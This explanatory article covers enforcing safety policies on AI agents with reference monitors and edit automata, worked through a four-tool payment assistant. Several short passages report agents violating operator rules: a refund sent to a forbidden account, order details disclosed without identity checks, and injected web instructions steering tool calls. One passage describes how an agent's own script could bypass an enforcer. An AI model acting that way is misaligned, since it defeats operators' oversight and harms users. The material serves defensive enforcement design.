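# Rewriting AI agents' plans to enforce safety policies

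## Agents, plans, policies and the point of enforcement

An AI agent is a program in which a learned model, today usually a language model, chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents read mailboxes, send payments, edit files and change bookings, and their operators usually write rules for them. *NOMOS* (2026) gives typical examples: money may go only to known counterparties, nobody may modify a basic-economy booking, and a destructive action needs the user's explicit confirmation. One way to enforce such rules is to put a component, called the enforcer, between the agent and the systems it acts on. The enforcer compares each action or plan the agent proposes with the rules, then passes on either the proposal or a replacement. Computer-security researchers developed this idea around 2000 for untrusted programs, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

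### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle at the centre of a coding agent. Software sends the user's request to the model, which outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call. A tool is any function the software can run for the model, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After running a requested tool, the software appends the result to the text the model has already received and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model outputs a message for the user with no further tool call.

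*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits an LLM agent into a model, a runtime and a tool runner. The model takes in text and produces text. The runtime searches that output for tool calls and later formats the results for the model to read. The tool runner executes the calls and holds whatever they change, such as account balances or order records. In this design, the model never acts on the world directly. After the runtime parses a payment call and before the tool runner executes it, the payment is only a structured request, made up of a function name and its arguments, and no money has moved.

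Some agents propose one action at a time, and others write out a whole plan first. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions drawn from the agent's tools. A plan lets an enforcer examine the last step before the first one runs. But later steps often depend on results that aren't available yet, such as an amount due that the agent will find only by opening an invoice. An operator also can't approve the possible routes in advance, since the same agent may take different routes through the same task on different runs. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports this variation, with routes ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

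### Where the enforcer sits

The easiest way to impose a rule is to write it into the model's instructions. According to Kaptein and colleagues, this makes violations rarer, but it doesn't stop an action once the model has requested it. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, a simulated shop required every refund to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A frontier model had this rule in its instructions but still tried to refund a credit-card purchase to the customer's PayPal account because the customer asked. The tools may not block such a call either, since according to *NOMOS*, tools in permissive environments execute calls that violate the rules.

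An enforcer meant to prevent violations therefore belongs between the runtime and the tool runner. A component that reads the logs afterwards can raise an alarm, which is sometimes enough, but it cannot recall an email or a bank transfer. Kaptein and colleagues treat checking after the fact as a fallback for when the operator does not control the environment where the agent runs, for instance when an outside supplier provides logs but no way to intercept calls.

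Security engineers call a component in this position a reference monitor. *Science of Security Historical Perspective* traces the term to Anderson in 1972 and says the monitor must gain control at every event relevant to the policy, block any event that would violate the policy, and stay protected from subversion.

An enforcer governs only the actions that pass through it, and the hard part with agents is making sure every action does. If the agent's own code calls the enforcer, that code can also skip the call. Even an enforcer that sits in the path of every official tool can miss actions if one of those tools runs arbitrary code. The agent could, for example, write a script that sends email without using the email tool. Kaptein and colleagues therefore describe the claim that an agent stays inside its governed environment as an architectural assumption, which nobody has proved. In *Edit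 Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) acknowledged much the same limit for ordinary programs, where a monitor may fail if the program can access a hardware device directly or corrupt the monitor's code or data.

The form in which an action reaches the enforcer also matters. *Tether* (2026) compares policies for an agent that handles files. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying, a policy can forbid it to upload any file that it copied from servers on a given list and has not rewritten since. If the agent has one general shell tool, each event is a string of command-line text, and the policy only approximates the same intent. This is unsurprising, since a shell offers many ways to copy a file and the enforcer would have to recognise them all.

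### An assistant with four tools

Consider an assistant that handles a user's account through four tools. `auth` establishes who the user is, `read` fetches account data, `pay` sends an amount to a recipient, and `confirm` confirms payment. The operator has three policies:

- The login policy forbids `read` before `auth`.
- The confirmation policy requires every `pay` to be followed eventually by a `confirm`.
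- The cap policy limits payments to any one recipient to 100 a day.

The cap and the confirmation rule resemble examples in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical study of enforcers for tool-using agents. The login policy simplifies a rule in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. In one τ-bench case that Kamath and colleagues describe, a customer wanted to return a digital camera. The agent looked up her order by its number and disclosed the details without verifying her identity, even though a second model was there to check the agent's output.

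A trace is the sequence of actions in a run, for example `auth`, `read`, `pay(Ana, 60)`, `confirm`. A prefix is the beginning of a trace up to some point, such as `auth`, `read` in this example. A run with an enforcer has two traces, the one the agent proposes and the one the tool runner executes. If the enforcer blocks a payment, the payment appears only in the proposed trace.

A policy divides traces into allowed and forbidden ones. It has to cover whole traces because a single action often carries too little information. For example, `pay(Ana, 60)` is fine in the morning but breaks the cap if the assistant repeats it in the afternoon. Real harm can also depend on the sequence of actions. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a database read followed by an email to an outside address, where neither step alone reveals a leak. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026)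 warns that an instruction planted in a web page can steer an agent through a series of calls that are each ordinary but harmful together. Access control, which sets permissions per user and per tool, usually ignores the history and so cannot distinguish an innocent email from one that leaks data.

An enforcer whose decisions depend on the history can keep a small record instead of rereading the whole history at every step. For the login policy, it needs one bit for whether `auth` has happened. For the cap, it needs a running total for each recipient and each day, and a clock that the agent cannot tamper with. The confirmation policy also needs one bit, for whether a payment is still waiting. The contents of this record need some care because, as *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* notes, richer policies come to depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write to.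 The enforcer in *NOMOS* therefore takes its facts only from actual tool results and what the user has written, never from the model's own claims.

A specification is a policy written in a formal language that a machine can check. Writing one tends to expose what the everyday wording left open. The τ-bench rule requires the agent to confirm the user's identity before proceeding with any task. Kamath and colleagues' version for order lookups requires an earlier search for the user, and it also requires that the search succeeded, that the order exists, and that it belongs to the user found. Without the ownership condition, a customer could log in as herself and read a stranger's order.

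The older security papers use "policy" more broadly. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) lets a policy apply to the whole set of runs that a program could produce, and he reserves "property" for a policy that can be checked on each run separately. Information flow is his example of a policy that is not a property. Whether a secret value influences a visible one depends on what the visible value would have been in other runs, which an enforcer watching a single run cannot see. All three of the assistant's policies are properties in his sense.

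### Safety and liveness

Properties differ in when a violation becomes visible. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions that the field still uses.

A safety property states that some bad thing never happens, where the bad thing occurs at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. Let P be the set of allowed traces, σ an infinite trace, and σᵢ its first i steps. P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢ followed by any continuation β is also outside P. A liveness property states that some good thing eventually happens. P is a liveness property if every finite trace α has at least one continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

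The login policy and the cap policy are both safety properties, because no later action can undo a violation of either. In the trace `read`, `auth`, the first action violates the login policy, and logging in afterward doesn't change that. Two `pay(Ana, 60)` actions on the same day bring the total to 120, which violates the cap policy. The policy counts payments made, so no later action can lower that total, and starting a new count at midnight doesn't undo the violation.

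The confirmation policy is not a safety property. The prefix `auth`, `pay(Ana, 60)` lacks a confirmation, but appending `confirm` puts that right, and the same goes for every finite prefix one could write down. No prefix is beyond repair, which makes the policy a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider treat rules of this form, under which any event of one type eventually leads to an event of another, as standard examples of liveness. (As worded, one `confirm` settles all the payments before it.)

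This difference affects when an enforcer can intervene. Under the login and cap policies, the enforcer can always stop the particular action that would complete the violation. Under the confirmation policy, there is no such action. The payment is permissible when the agent proposes it, and a confirmation remains possible until the run ends. If the run ends without one, the violation is certain, but the money has already gone. This policy is easier to check against a finished plan. If the plan contains a `pay` with no `confirm` after it, the enforcer can detect the defect before anything runs, provided that the agent will stick to the plan.

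Availability, the demand that no user wait forever for a resource, is not a safety property, but Schneider observes that it becomes one if the policy sets a maximum waiting time. Similarly, "no more than ten further actions may pass after a `pay` without a `confirm`" is a safety property, because nothing that happens after the eleventh unconfirmed action can undo the violation. Ligatti and colleagues class a very similar rule, that a program must release every resource within ten steps, as a mixture of safety and liveness. The two accounts are consistent because this rule requires the release to happen, whereas Schneider's forbids only the excessive wait. A program that halts after eight steps without releasing therefore violates the rule of Ligatti and colleagues, although it could have complied by continuing and releasing at the ninth step. Anyone who writes a deadline into a policy has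 to decide whether the action must happen or only an excessive wait is forbidden.

### What an enforcer can do with a proposal

Schneider analysed monitors that could only terminate the program. Ligatti and colleagues added the ability to drop individual actions and insert new ones, and called a monitor with all of these abilities an edit automaton. Language models make another remedy possible, because an agent can read an objection and try again.

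| Response | What happens | Example with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The tool runner executes the action as proposed | `read` after `auth` |
| Stop the run | Nothing further executes | `read` before `auth` ends the session |
| Drop | The action does not execute and the run continues | A second `pay(Ana, 60)` on one day never reaches the bank |
| Insert | An additional action executes | `auth` runs ahead of a premature `read` |
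| Replace | A different action executes instead | `pay(Ana, 40)` takes the place of the second `pay(Ana, 60)` |
| Ask for a new proposal | Nothing executes, and the model has to propose again | The model learns that no login has taken place and proposes `auth` |

Replacing an action amounts to dropping it and inserting another, but unlike dropping alone, it raises the question of whether the new action is useful. The payment of 40 respects the cap, but the cap policy does not cover whether a part payment is of any use to Ana or to the user who owed her 60.

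Insertion has a limit that the table does not show. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot produce data it does not have, such as secret keys and passwords. If `auth` needs the user's password, an enforcer without the password cannot insert a working `auth` and must use one of the other responses.

Asking the model again can work because its output is sampled from a probability distribution, so another attempt may produce a different result. It may also produce the same one, and Kamath and colleagues limit the number of retries. A human reviewer can also take part. Kaptein and colleagues treat an approval request as another step in the run, but a policy for when to request approval must still be supplied.

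Dropping an agent's action still affects what the agent does next, because the loop must return some result to the model, if only an error message, and the model's next proposal depends on that result. Ray deliberately leaves such effects out of his basic account of blocking, which treats a blocked action as one with no external effect, and covers them in a separate analysis.

### Soundness and transparency

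Ligatti and colleagues require an enforcer to be sound and transparent. An enforcer is sound if the executed trace complies with the policy whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it leaves a proposed trace that already complies unchanged, or changes it only into one that counts as equivalent.

Soundness and transparency are each trivial to achieve alone. An enforcer that executes nothing is sound for all three of the assistant's policies, and one that allows everything is transparent. Less extreme enforcers can also fail one of the two. Suppose the enforcer permits one payment per recipient per day, of at most 100. It never lets the assistant break the cap, so it is sound, but it isn't transparent because it blocks the second of two payments of 30 to the same recipient on the same day, which the cap allows.

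A sound enforcer guarantees only compliance with the policy as written, so the user's task may still fail. A transparent enforcer must preserve a proposed trace only if the whole trace complies. If the agent proposes one forbidden `read` and then ten harmless actions, an enforcer may discard all eleven and still be transparent.

How much change "equivalent" permits depends on the setting. Ligatti and colleagues give the example that on some systems, closing a file once has the same effect as closing it twice. Ray uses a stricter definition for gates, which are enforcers that must decide on each action immediately, before it takes irreversible effect. The executed trace must match a compliant proposed trace at every step, so a gate cannot even delay an action. Under the confirmation policy, delay can prevent a compliant plan from finishing. An enforcer could hold back each `pay` until the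 agent proposes `confirm` and then release both, which would preserve the actions and their order. But if the agent waits for the payment's receipt before proposing `confirm`, neither action is ever executed.

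## How an edit automaton transforms a sequence of actions

### Schneider's security automata

The monitors that Schneider analysed in 2000 could only stop a program, so his model of them, which he called a security automaton, only had to recognise when a sequence of actions goes wrong. It has a set Q of states, a set Q₀ of initial states, a set I of input symbols (here, actions), and a transition function δ. For each state and symbol, δ gives the states to which the machine may move. The machine keeps track of every state it could be in, starting with Q₀, and updates this set at each symbol. If the set becomes empty, the machine rejects the sequence.

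In Schneider's standard example, a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file. In the "file read" state, it has a transition for every action except sending, so it cannot proceed if the program tries to send a message.

The assistant's login policy has almost the same shape. The automaton starts in state `out`, which has a transition for every action except `read`. The action `auth` leads to state `in`, which has a transition for every action.

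A monitor can use this recogniser to enforce the policy by simulating the automaton as the program runs. Before the program takes an action, the monitor passes that action to the simulation. If the automaton has a transition for the action from its current state, the program takes the action and the simulation changes state. Otherwise the monitor terminates the program. Erlingsson and Schneider built prototypes for Intel machine code and the Java virtual machine that insert the simulation into the program, with state variables that only the added code can access.

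Terminating a run cannot add an action that a policy requires. Another of Schneider's automata is meant to ensure that a shop serves a customer who has paid. It rejects any action after the payment except serving, but the shop can satisfy it by taking the money and doing nothing. Ending the run after a `pay` likewise breaks the assistant's confirmation policy.

### Four machines

In their 2003 paper, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker kept the state machine that watches actions one at a time, but gave it an output. The monitor's input is the sequence of actions that the program tries to perform, and its output is the sequence that the rest of the world observes. Schneider's monitor is the weakest of four such transformers, which differ in what they may do with an action.

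The table shows what a sensibly written machine of each kind could output under the login policy when given the bad proposal `read`, `auth`, `pay(Ana, 60)`.

| Machine | What it may do with an action | Executed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Pass it, or stop the run | Nothing |
| Suppression automaton | Pass it, drop it, or stop the run | `auth`, `pay(Ana, 60)` |
| Insertion automaton | Pass it, insert other actions ahead of it, or stop the run | `auth`, `read`, `auth`, `pay(Ana, 60)` |
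| Edit automaton | Any of the above | `auth`, `read`, `pay(Ana, 60)` |

All four executed traces comply, but they differ in how much of the agent's work they keep. The insertion automaton also leaves in a redundant login because it cannot remove the agent's own `auth`.

Dropping and inserting actions are useful in different situations, and Ligatti and colleagues give an example of each. Suppose a system has both an unauthenticated and an authenticated login, and a policy requires anyone who logs in to use the authenticated one. On this system, an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one counts as equivalent to the authenticated login alone. A suppression automaton can therefore drop the unauthenticated login, and if the authenticated one follows, the result is equivalent to the original sequence. An insertion automaton has no good option. It could add an authenticated login,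 but the program may be about to propose one, and two authenticated logins are not equivalent to one on this system.

Their example for insertion is the San Francisco cable car. Passengers must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. If a passenger boards without having shown a ticket, an insertion automaton inserts the action of showing it to the driver. A suppression automaton can't insert that action, and if it drops the boarding, it may ruin the trip of someone who was about to take out a ticket. Dropping therefore suits actions that turn out to be unnecessary, while inserting suits actions that are harmless to repeat. An edit automaton can do both, and its most important ability is to drop an action now and insert the same action later.

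### The formal definition

Let A be the set of actions. Ligatti and colleagues define an edit automaton over A as a 5-tuple (Q, q₀, δ, γ, ω). Q is the set of states, finite or countably infinite, and q₀ is the start state. The other three parts are functions that need not have a value for every action and state:

- δ(a, q) is the state that follows when the machine consumes action a in state q.
- ω(a, q) is + if the consumed action passes into the output and − if it does not. It has a value exactly where δ has one.
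- γ(a, q) is a pair (τ, q′), where τ is a finite, non-empty sequence of actions to insert and q′ is the state that follows. It never has a value where δ has one, so the machine never has to choose between rules.

The machine's configuration is a pair (σ, q), where σ is the sequence of actions still to process and q is the current state. Writing σ as a; σ′ separates the next action, a, from the rest, σ′. Each step follows one of four rules.

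| Rule | Condition | Output | Next configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | δ(a, q) = q′ and ω(a, q) = + | a | (σ′, q′) |
| Drop | δ(a, q) = q′ and ω(a, q) = − | nothing | (σ′, q′) |
| Insert | γ(a, q) = (τ, q′) | τ | (σ, q′) |
| Stop | neither δ nor γ has a value | nothing | no input left, state q |

An edit automaton without γ, the function that inserts actions, is a suppression automaton. Without ω, the function that decides whether to suppress an action, it lets every action it consumes pass and is an insertion automaton. Without either function, it is a truncation automaton.

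After an insertion, the next configuration contains σ, not σ′, so the machine examines the action that triggered the insertion again from the new state. Replacing an action b with an action c therefore takes two steps. The machine first inserts c and moves to a state in which the rule for b is to drop it, then drops b. A machine could also insert actions forever and never get past the waiting action. The definitions of enforcement in the 2003 paper exclude this by requiring the machine to finish processing every input, and all inputs in that paper are finite.

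Two of the four rules, inserting and dropping, are enough. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) reduces the definition to a triple (Q, q₀, δ), in which δ takes a state and an action and returns a new state together with either one action to insert or an instruction to drop. This machine passes an action by inserting a copy and then dropping the original, and it stops the run by dropping everything from then on. The smaller machine makes proofs easier, and the paper uses it to extend the theory to programs that may never terminate. The 5-tuple is easier to use when working examples by hand.

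### Inserting a login before an early `read`

For the login policy, let the edit automaton have three states: `out` (nobody has logged in), `inserted` (the enforcer has logged the user in) and `in` (the agent has proposed its own login). The example supposes that the enforcer holds credentials with which `auth` will work. The rules are:

- In `out`, `auth` passes and leads to `in`. A `read` triggers the insertion of `auth` and leads to `inserted`. Any other action passes and the state stays the same.
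- In `inserted`, the machine drops `auth` and moves to `in`. Any other action passes and the state stays the same.
- In `in`, every action passes.

The agent proposes `read`, `auth`, `pay(Ana, 60)`.

| Step | State | Next input action | Rule | Output | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `out` | `read` | Insert | `auth` | `inserted` |
| 2 | `inserted` | `read` | Pass | `read` | `inserted` |
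| 3 | `inserted` | `auth` | Drop | nothing | `in` |
| 4 | `in` | `pay(Ana, 60)` | Pass | `pay(Ana, 60)` | `in` |

The machine takes four steps to process three proposed actions because it examines `read` twice. In effect, it swaps the first two actions. Ligatti and colleagues attribute part of the edit automaton's strength to its ability to insert a required action early and suppress it if the program proposes it later.

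If the agent logs in before it reads, only the pass rule applies and the trace is unchanged, so the enforcer is transparent. It is sound because no `read` can pass in the state `out`. The login policy doesn't require the enforcer to drop the agent's late `auth`. An author might let it through if, for instance, the agent needs the result of its own call.

Programmers have used edit automata in much this way on Android phones. *Policy Enforcement with Proactive Libraries* (Riganelli, Micucci and Mariani, 2017) describes a small recording app that keeps control of the microphone when the user switches to another app, so no other app can use it. The automaton follows the app's calls to create a recorder and start recording. If the app's screen disappears before the app has released the microphone, the automaton inserts the missing release. A fuller version creates the recorder again when the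 user returns. The automaton's author needs to know only the recording library's interface and the notifications that Android sends to every app, so the same automaton can repair apps whose code the author has never seen. A release is also convenient to insert, because it needs no password and nothing has to wait for it.

### Holding a payment back until its confirmation

The confirmation policy requires a different technique, because the enforcer can't determine at a `pay` whether a `confirm` will follow. Stopping at the payment may cut short a run that would have complied. A suppression automaton can drop the payment but can't restore it when the confirmation arrives. An insertion automaton could insert the payment and its own confirmation and then stop, but that too cuts short any compliant run with more actions to come.

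An edit automaton can drop the payment, remember it, and insert it later. Its state is the list of actions it is holding, which is empty at the start. The rules are:

- While the list is empty, the machine drops a `pay` and puts it on the list. Any other action passes.
- While the list contains something, the machine drops every action except `confirm` and adds it to the end of the list. When `confirm` arrives, the machine inserts the whole list in its original order and empties it, after which `confirm` passes.

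The agent now proposes `auth`, `pay(Ana, 60)`, `read`, `confirm`.

| Step | List before | Next input action | Rule | Output | List after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | `auth` | Pass | `auth` | empty |
| 2 | empty | `pay(Ana, 60)` | Drop | nothing | `pay(Ana, 60)` |
| 3 | `pay(Ana, 60)` | `read` | Drop | nothing | `pay(Ana, 60)`, `read` |
| 4 | `pay(Ana, 60)`, `read` | `confirm` | Insert | `pay(Ana, 60)`, `read` | empty |
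| 5 | empty | `confirm` | Pass | `confirm` | empty |

The output is the same as the input, but nothing after `auth` ran until the agent proposed `confirm`. If the agent had never proposed it, only `auth` would have run and no money would have moved.

The policy allows a `read`, but in step 3 the machine holds it to preserve the order of the actions. If the `read` ran before the payment, it would fetch the balance from before the payment, whereas the agent asked for the balance afterwards. Where the order of two actions makes no difference, the machine can let one through while it holds the other. Ligatti and colleagues built an automaton for a market in which customers take apples and pay for them, in either order. If a customer pays first, the automaton holds the payment but lets the customer go on browsing, then releases both actions together when the customer takes the apples. If a customer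 takes the apples first, the automaton stops the run with a warning unless the customer pays at once.

Between steps 4 and 5, the payment has gone out but the confirmation hasn't. In the theory this is harmless because the automaton always finishes processing the waiting `confirm`. A real enforcer could crash at that point, so a careful implementation would treat the release as a single transaction, or at least be able to finish it after a restart.

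Ligatti and colleagues give a general construction that applies the same technique without rules written for a particular policy. Its state records the actions output so far, the actions currently held, and a flag that marks a release in progress. When a new action arrives, the machine checks whether the output so far, the held actions and the new action together form a compliant trace. If they don't, it holds the new action too. If they do, it outputs the held actions one at a time, then a copy of the new action, and finally drops the original. On the four actions above, this takes eight steps and produces the same output. The construction requires that a computer can check the policy on any finite trace. The empty trace must also comply, because otherwise the enforcer would be in violation before it output anything.

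For a finite run, the machine therefore outputs the longest compliant prefix of the agent's proposed actions. This treats bad traces rather strictly. Given `read`, `auth`, `pay(Ana, 60)` under the login policy, the general construction would hold all three actions forever, because no later action can make the opening `read` compliant. The handwritten automaton, which inserts `auth`, is also sound and transparent, but it preserves most of the agent's work. Researchers later disagreed about how an enforcer should edit bad traces.

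### What hold-and-release assumes

Ligatti and colleagues say that the monitor "feigns" acceptance of the program's requests until it can confirm that the whole sequence is valid. Databases have long done something similar. They can record a transaction's intended changes in a separate file and apply them only once the transaction completes, so that a failed transaction leaves no trace. A virtual machine can also run a program on a copy of the system and make the effects visible to the outside later.

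In both cases the pretence works because the monitor can compute what each action would have returned. If a program changes a record and then reads it back, the database can answer from its list of intended changes. The 2005 paper explicitly assumes that the monitor has the same computational capabilities as the system that observes its output. This assumption fails if a program sends an email, waits for the reply and then does something forbidden with the reply. The monitor could not have held the email back without writing the reply itself, because no real reply would have come.

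The monitor must also hold only actions that can be delayed, because an action whose effect depends on the time may do something different when it is released. For example, an order to buy shares at the market price may go through at a different price, and a payment the assistant proposes just before midnight would count towards the next day's cap if the monitor released it just after. The program determines how long the delay lasts. Under the rules above, one unconfirmed payment holds up every later action, and the list of held actions can grow for as long as the run continues.

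These assumptions also explain why the two theories seem to disagree. Schneider considered monitors that replace a forbidden step with an acceptable one, and judged them not materially different from monitors that halt the program. Ligatti and colleagues found their editing monitors strictly more powerful. Both were right, because the extra power depends on the monitor's ability to delay actions. The 2003 paper also considers programs that need each action to return a value before they continue, as most language-model agents do, and for these it sets the same step-by-step requirement that Ray sets for gates. If such a program may propose actions in any order, all four machines can enforce exactly the same policies.

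## Which policies editing can enforce

An edit automaton can enforce the confirmation policy by holding payments back, but a machine that can only stop the agent's run cannot enforce it. The edit automaton loses this advantage if the agent waits for the result of each action before proposing the next. An enforcer's capabilities therefore depend on how closely its output has to follow the agent's proposals and how much control it has over each action.

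### Precise and effective enforcement

In their 2003 paper, Ligatti and colleagues define two standards for a machine that turns a proposed trace σ into an executed trace σ′. Both require the machine to finish processing σ, and both require σ′ to comply with the policy. They differ in what they demand when σ already complies:

- Precise enforcement requires the machine to output each action of σ, unchanged, before it considers the next one.
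- Effective enforcement requires only that σ′ be equivalent to σ.

Two equivalent traces may, for example, open the same two files in different orders, or one may use a single command where the other opens a connection and then sends data. The only restriction is that if two traces are equivalent, a policy must allow both or neither.

Even if each trace is equivalent only to itself, effective enforcement lets the machine delay actions. The automaton that holds `pay(Ana, 60)` until the agent proposes `confirm` outputs the same actions in the same order, so it enforces the confirmation policy effectively. It doesn't enforce the policy precisely, because it hasn't output the payment when it considers the next action.

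Precise enforcement works only for safety properties. If a policy on finite traces isn't a safety property, some forbidden trace σ can be extended into a compliant one. The machine must output each action of σ as the agent proposes it, because the agent may go on to complete the compliant trace. But if the agent stops at σ, the machine has executed a forbidden trace. For the confirmation policy, σ is a single `pay`, and adding `confirm` makes it compliant. Editing doesn't help, because dropping the payment or inserting something before it would alter the compliant trace `pay`, `confirm`.

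Conversely, a monitor that can only stop runs can precisely enforce any safety property that a computer can check, except the policy that forbids every trace, including the empty one. Ligatti and colleagues point out in their 2005 paper that no monitor can enforce this policy, because every possible output violates it.

The argument against precise enforcement assumes that the agent may stop or continue in any way. If something rules out certain runs, an enforcer can exploit that. Ligatti and colleagues describe a system in which every program closes its open resources before it exits. A monitor in that system can let a program open a resource at once, because the program cannot exit without closing it. Similarly, if the software around the assistant always executed `confirm` before ending a run with an unconfirmed payment, an enforcer could let each `pay` through immediately. The operator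 would then be relying on that software to enforce the policy.

If a monitor knows which runs are possible, its ability to edit affects which policies it can enforce, even in lockstep. Suppose every run acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and releases it, and the policy requires at least one use. An insertion automaton can pass each action as it comes and insert a use before the release if there hasn't been one, but a suppression automaton cannot add the missing use.

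### The infinite renewal condition

If all runs are finite, the general hold-and-release construction can effectively enforce any policy that a computer can check and that allows the empty trace. To find where this power ends, Ligatti and colleagues considered programs that may run forever, and defined a class of policies called infinite renewal properties. P is an infinite renewal property if, for every infinite trace σ,

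P allows σ ⇔ P allows infinitely many finite prefixes of σ.

The automaton can release everything it holds whenever it reaches an allowed prefix. An infinite trace must have infinitely many allowed prefixes if it is allowed, and only finitely many if it is forbidden.

The confirmation policy satisfies the condition. If a compliant infinite trace contains infinitely many payments, it must also contain infinitely many confirmations, and every prefix that ends in a `confirm` complies because one confirmation settles all the payments before it. If the trace contains only finitely many payments, every prefix that extends past the last payment's confirmation complies. Conversely, if an infinite trace has infinitely many compliant prefixes, each payment in the trace falls within a compliant prefix, which must also include a later `confirm`, so the whole trace complies.

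A small change to the policy breaks this. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, so that only `confirm(1)` settles `pay(1)`. (The numbers identify payments, and the example leaves out recipients and amounts.) The agent then makes overlapping payments:

| Step | Action | Payments still unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pay(1)` | 1 |
| 2 | `pay(2)` | 1, 2 |
| 3 | `confirm(1)` | 2 |
| 4 | `pay(3)` | 2, 3 |
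| 5 | `confirm(2)` | 3 |
| 6 | `pay(4)` | 3, 4 |
| 7 | `confirm(3)` | 4 |

If this pattern continues forever, every payment receives its confirmation within three steps, so the infinite trace complies. But at least one payment is always outstanding, so the only compliant prefix is the empty one, and the hold-and-release automaton would never output anything. Ligatti and colleagues use this pattern for a program that opens and closes resources, and show that two resources are enough to cause the problem if the program keeps reopening one before closing the other. With a single resource, each opening and closing forms a complete transaction, so the policy is enforceable.

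The failure depends on plain equality. If the operator doesn't care what order unrelated payments go out in, an automaton can hold each payment separately and release it with its own confirmation, so every payment in the table would go through.

A policy can also fail the condition in the opposite direction, by allowing infinitely many prefixes of a trace it forbids. "Every run must end" forbids all infinite traces but allows their finite prefixes, because each prefix is a run that has ended. An enforcer that leaves compliant runs unchanged must pass each prefix, so it passes the whole infinite trace. A limit on the number of steps avoids this because it is a safety property.

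Edit automata can enforce every renewal property that is computable and allows the empty trace. The proof uses the same hold-and-release construction, which works as before on finite inputs. If the input is infinite and compliant, the automaton releases held actions infinitely often, so it eventually releases every action. If the input is infinite and forbidden, it has a last compliant prefix. The automaton releases that prefix and holds everything afterwards, so its output is finite and compliant.

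Edit automata can do almost nothing beyond this if equivalence means equality. The program may stop at any moment, so the output must comply whenever the automaton has processed all the input so far. To output an infinite trace in full, the automaton must therefore normally pass through infinitely many compliant prefixes. The exception is when only one compliant continuation exists and the automaton can compute it, because it can then ignore the program and generate the rest itself. Suppose a policy allows a run to do nothing, but requires any run that starts sending `ping` signals to send them forever and do nothing else. After the first `ping`, the automaton can send the remaining signals on its own. Ligatti and colleagues consider this exception a minor addition. They found no comparably simple description of what edit automata can enforce under looser kinds of equivalence.

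Every safety property is a renewal property, because a compliant trace has only compliant prefixes and a forbidden trace has none after the violation. The renewal class also contains some liveness properties, such as the confirmation policy, and some policies that are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, a policy of the last kind might require the agent to complete every transaction it starts and never to begin one with a forbidden step.

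Agents' runs end, so editing can still, in principle, enforce a policy that fails the renewal condition. The problem in a finite run is delay. If payments overlap and are confirmed separately, the automaton would release nothing until no payment was outstanding, which might not happen until the end of the run.

### Rewriting a program before it runs

An enforcer can also change the program itself before it runs. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares this technique, program rewriting, with static analysis and execution monitoring. Static analysis examines a program before it runs and accepts or rejects it, while execution monitoring intervenes when a running program is about to violate the policy.

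One formal model treats an untrusted program as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with three tapes. The input tape contains what the program will learn only as it runs, such as what the user types. The work tape is the program's private memory, and the trace tape records the events that an enforcer can see. No enforcer can enforce a policy if the relevant events never reach the trace tape. Even when they do, a particular enforcer may lack the computing power to prevent a violation, though a different one might succeed.

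Static analysis can enforce exactly those policies for which an algorithm can decide in finite time whether any given program complies. Monitors that can read the program's text can enforce strictly more. Rewriters can enforce every policy that monitors can, because a rewriter can build the monitor into the program, as Erlingsson and Schneider did. Hamlen and colleagues found that rewriters can't enforce some policies in the class that earlier theory assigned to monitors, but monitors can't enforce those policies either. That class is therefore only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce, and they can enforce exactly the policies in it that rewriters can also enforce.

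Hamlen concludes in his dissertation that rewriting can enforce strictly more policies than all other known approaches combined. According to Ligatti and colleagues, the class of policies that rewriting can enforce matches no level of the arithmetic hierarchy, which ranks undecidable problems by how many alternating "for all" and "there exists" conditions are needed to state them.

This classification only partly fits language-model agents. If an agent writes a script, software can rewrite the script before running it. But if the agent proposes tool calls one at a time, the enforcer has no program text from which it could usefully predict later calls, so it must rely on monitoring.

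### Actions outside the enforcer's control

So far, we have assumed that the enforcer can drop or insert any action. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin and colleagues divide actions into controllable ones, which the enforcer can prevent, and observable ones, which it can see but not prevent. The passing of time is a typical observable action. Suppose the operator requires a `confirm` within ten minutes of each `pay`. This is a safety property, because nothing can undo a missed deadline. But the violation occurs when ten minutes pass without a `confirm`, and stopping the agent doesn't prevent that. An enforcer that can only stop runs can enforce a safety property only if every violation happens at a controllable action.

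It can be hard to tell whether a policy meets this requirement. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete for policies that a finite-state machine can recognise. An algorithm can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the policy, but all known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems can take exponential time. If the policy is enforceable, the algorithm also constructs an enforcer. For context-free policies, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

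Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, divide actions more finely, because an enforcer that can block an action may be unable to perform it. They call an action "controllable" only if the enforcer can both block and insert it.

| Kind of action | Can the enforcer block it? | Can the enforcer insert it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
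| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email |
| Insertable | No | Yes | An extra delay before a request |
| Observable | No | No | The passing of time |

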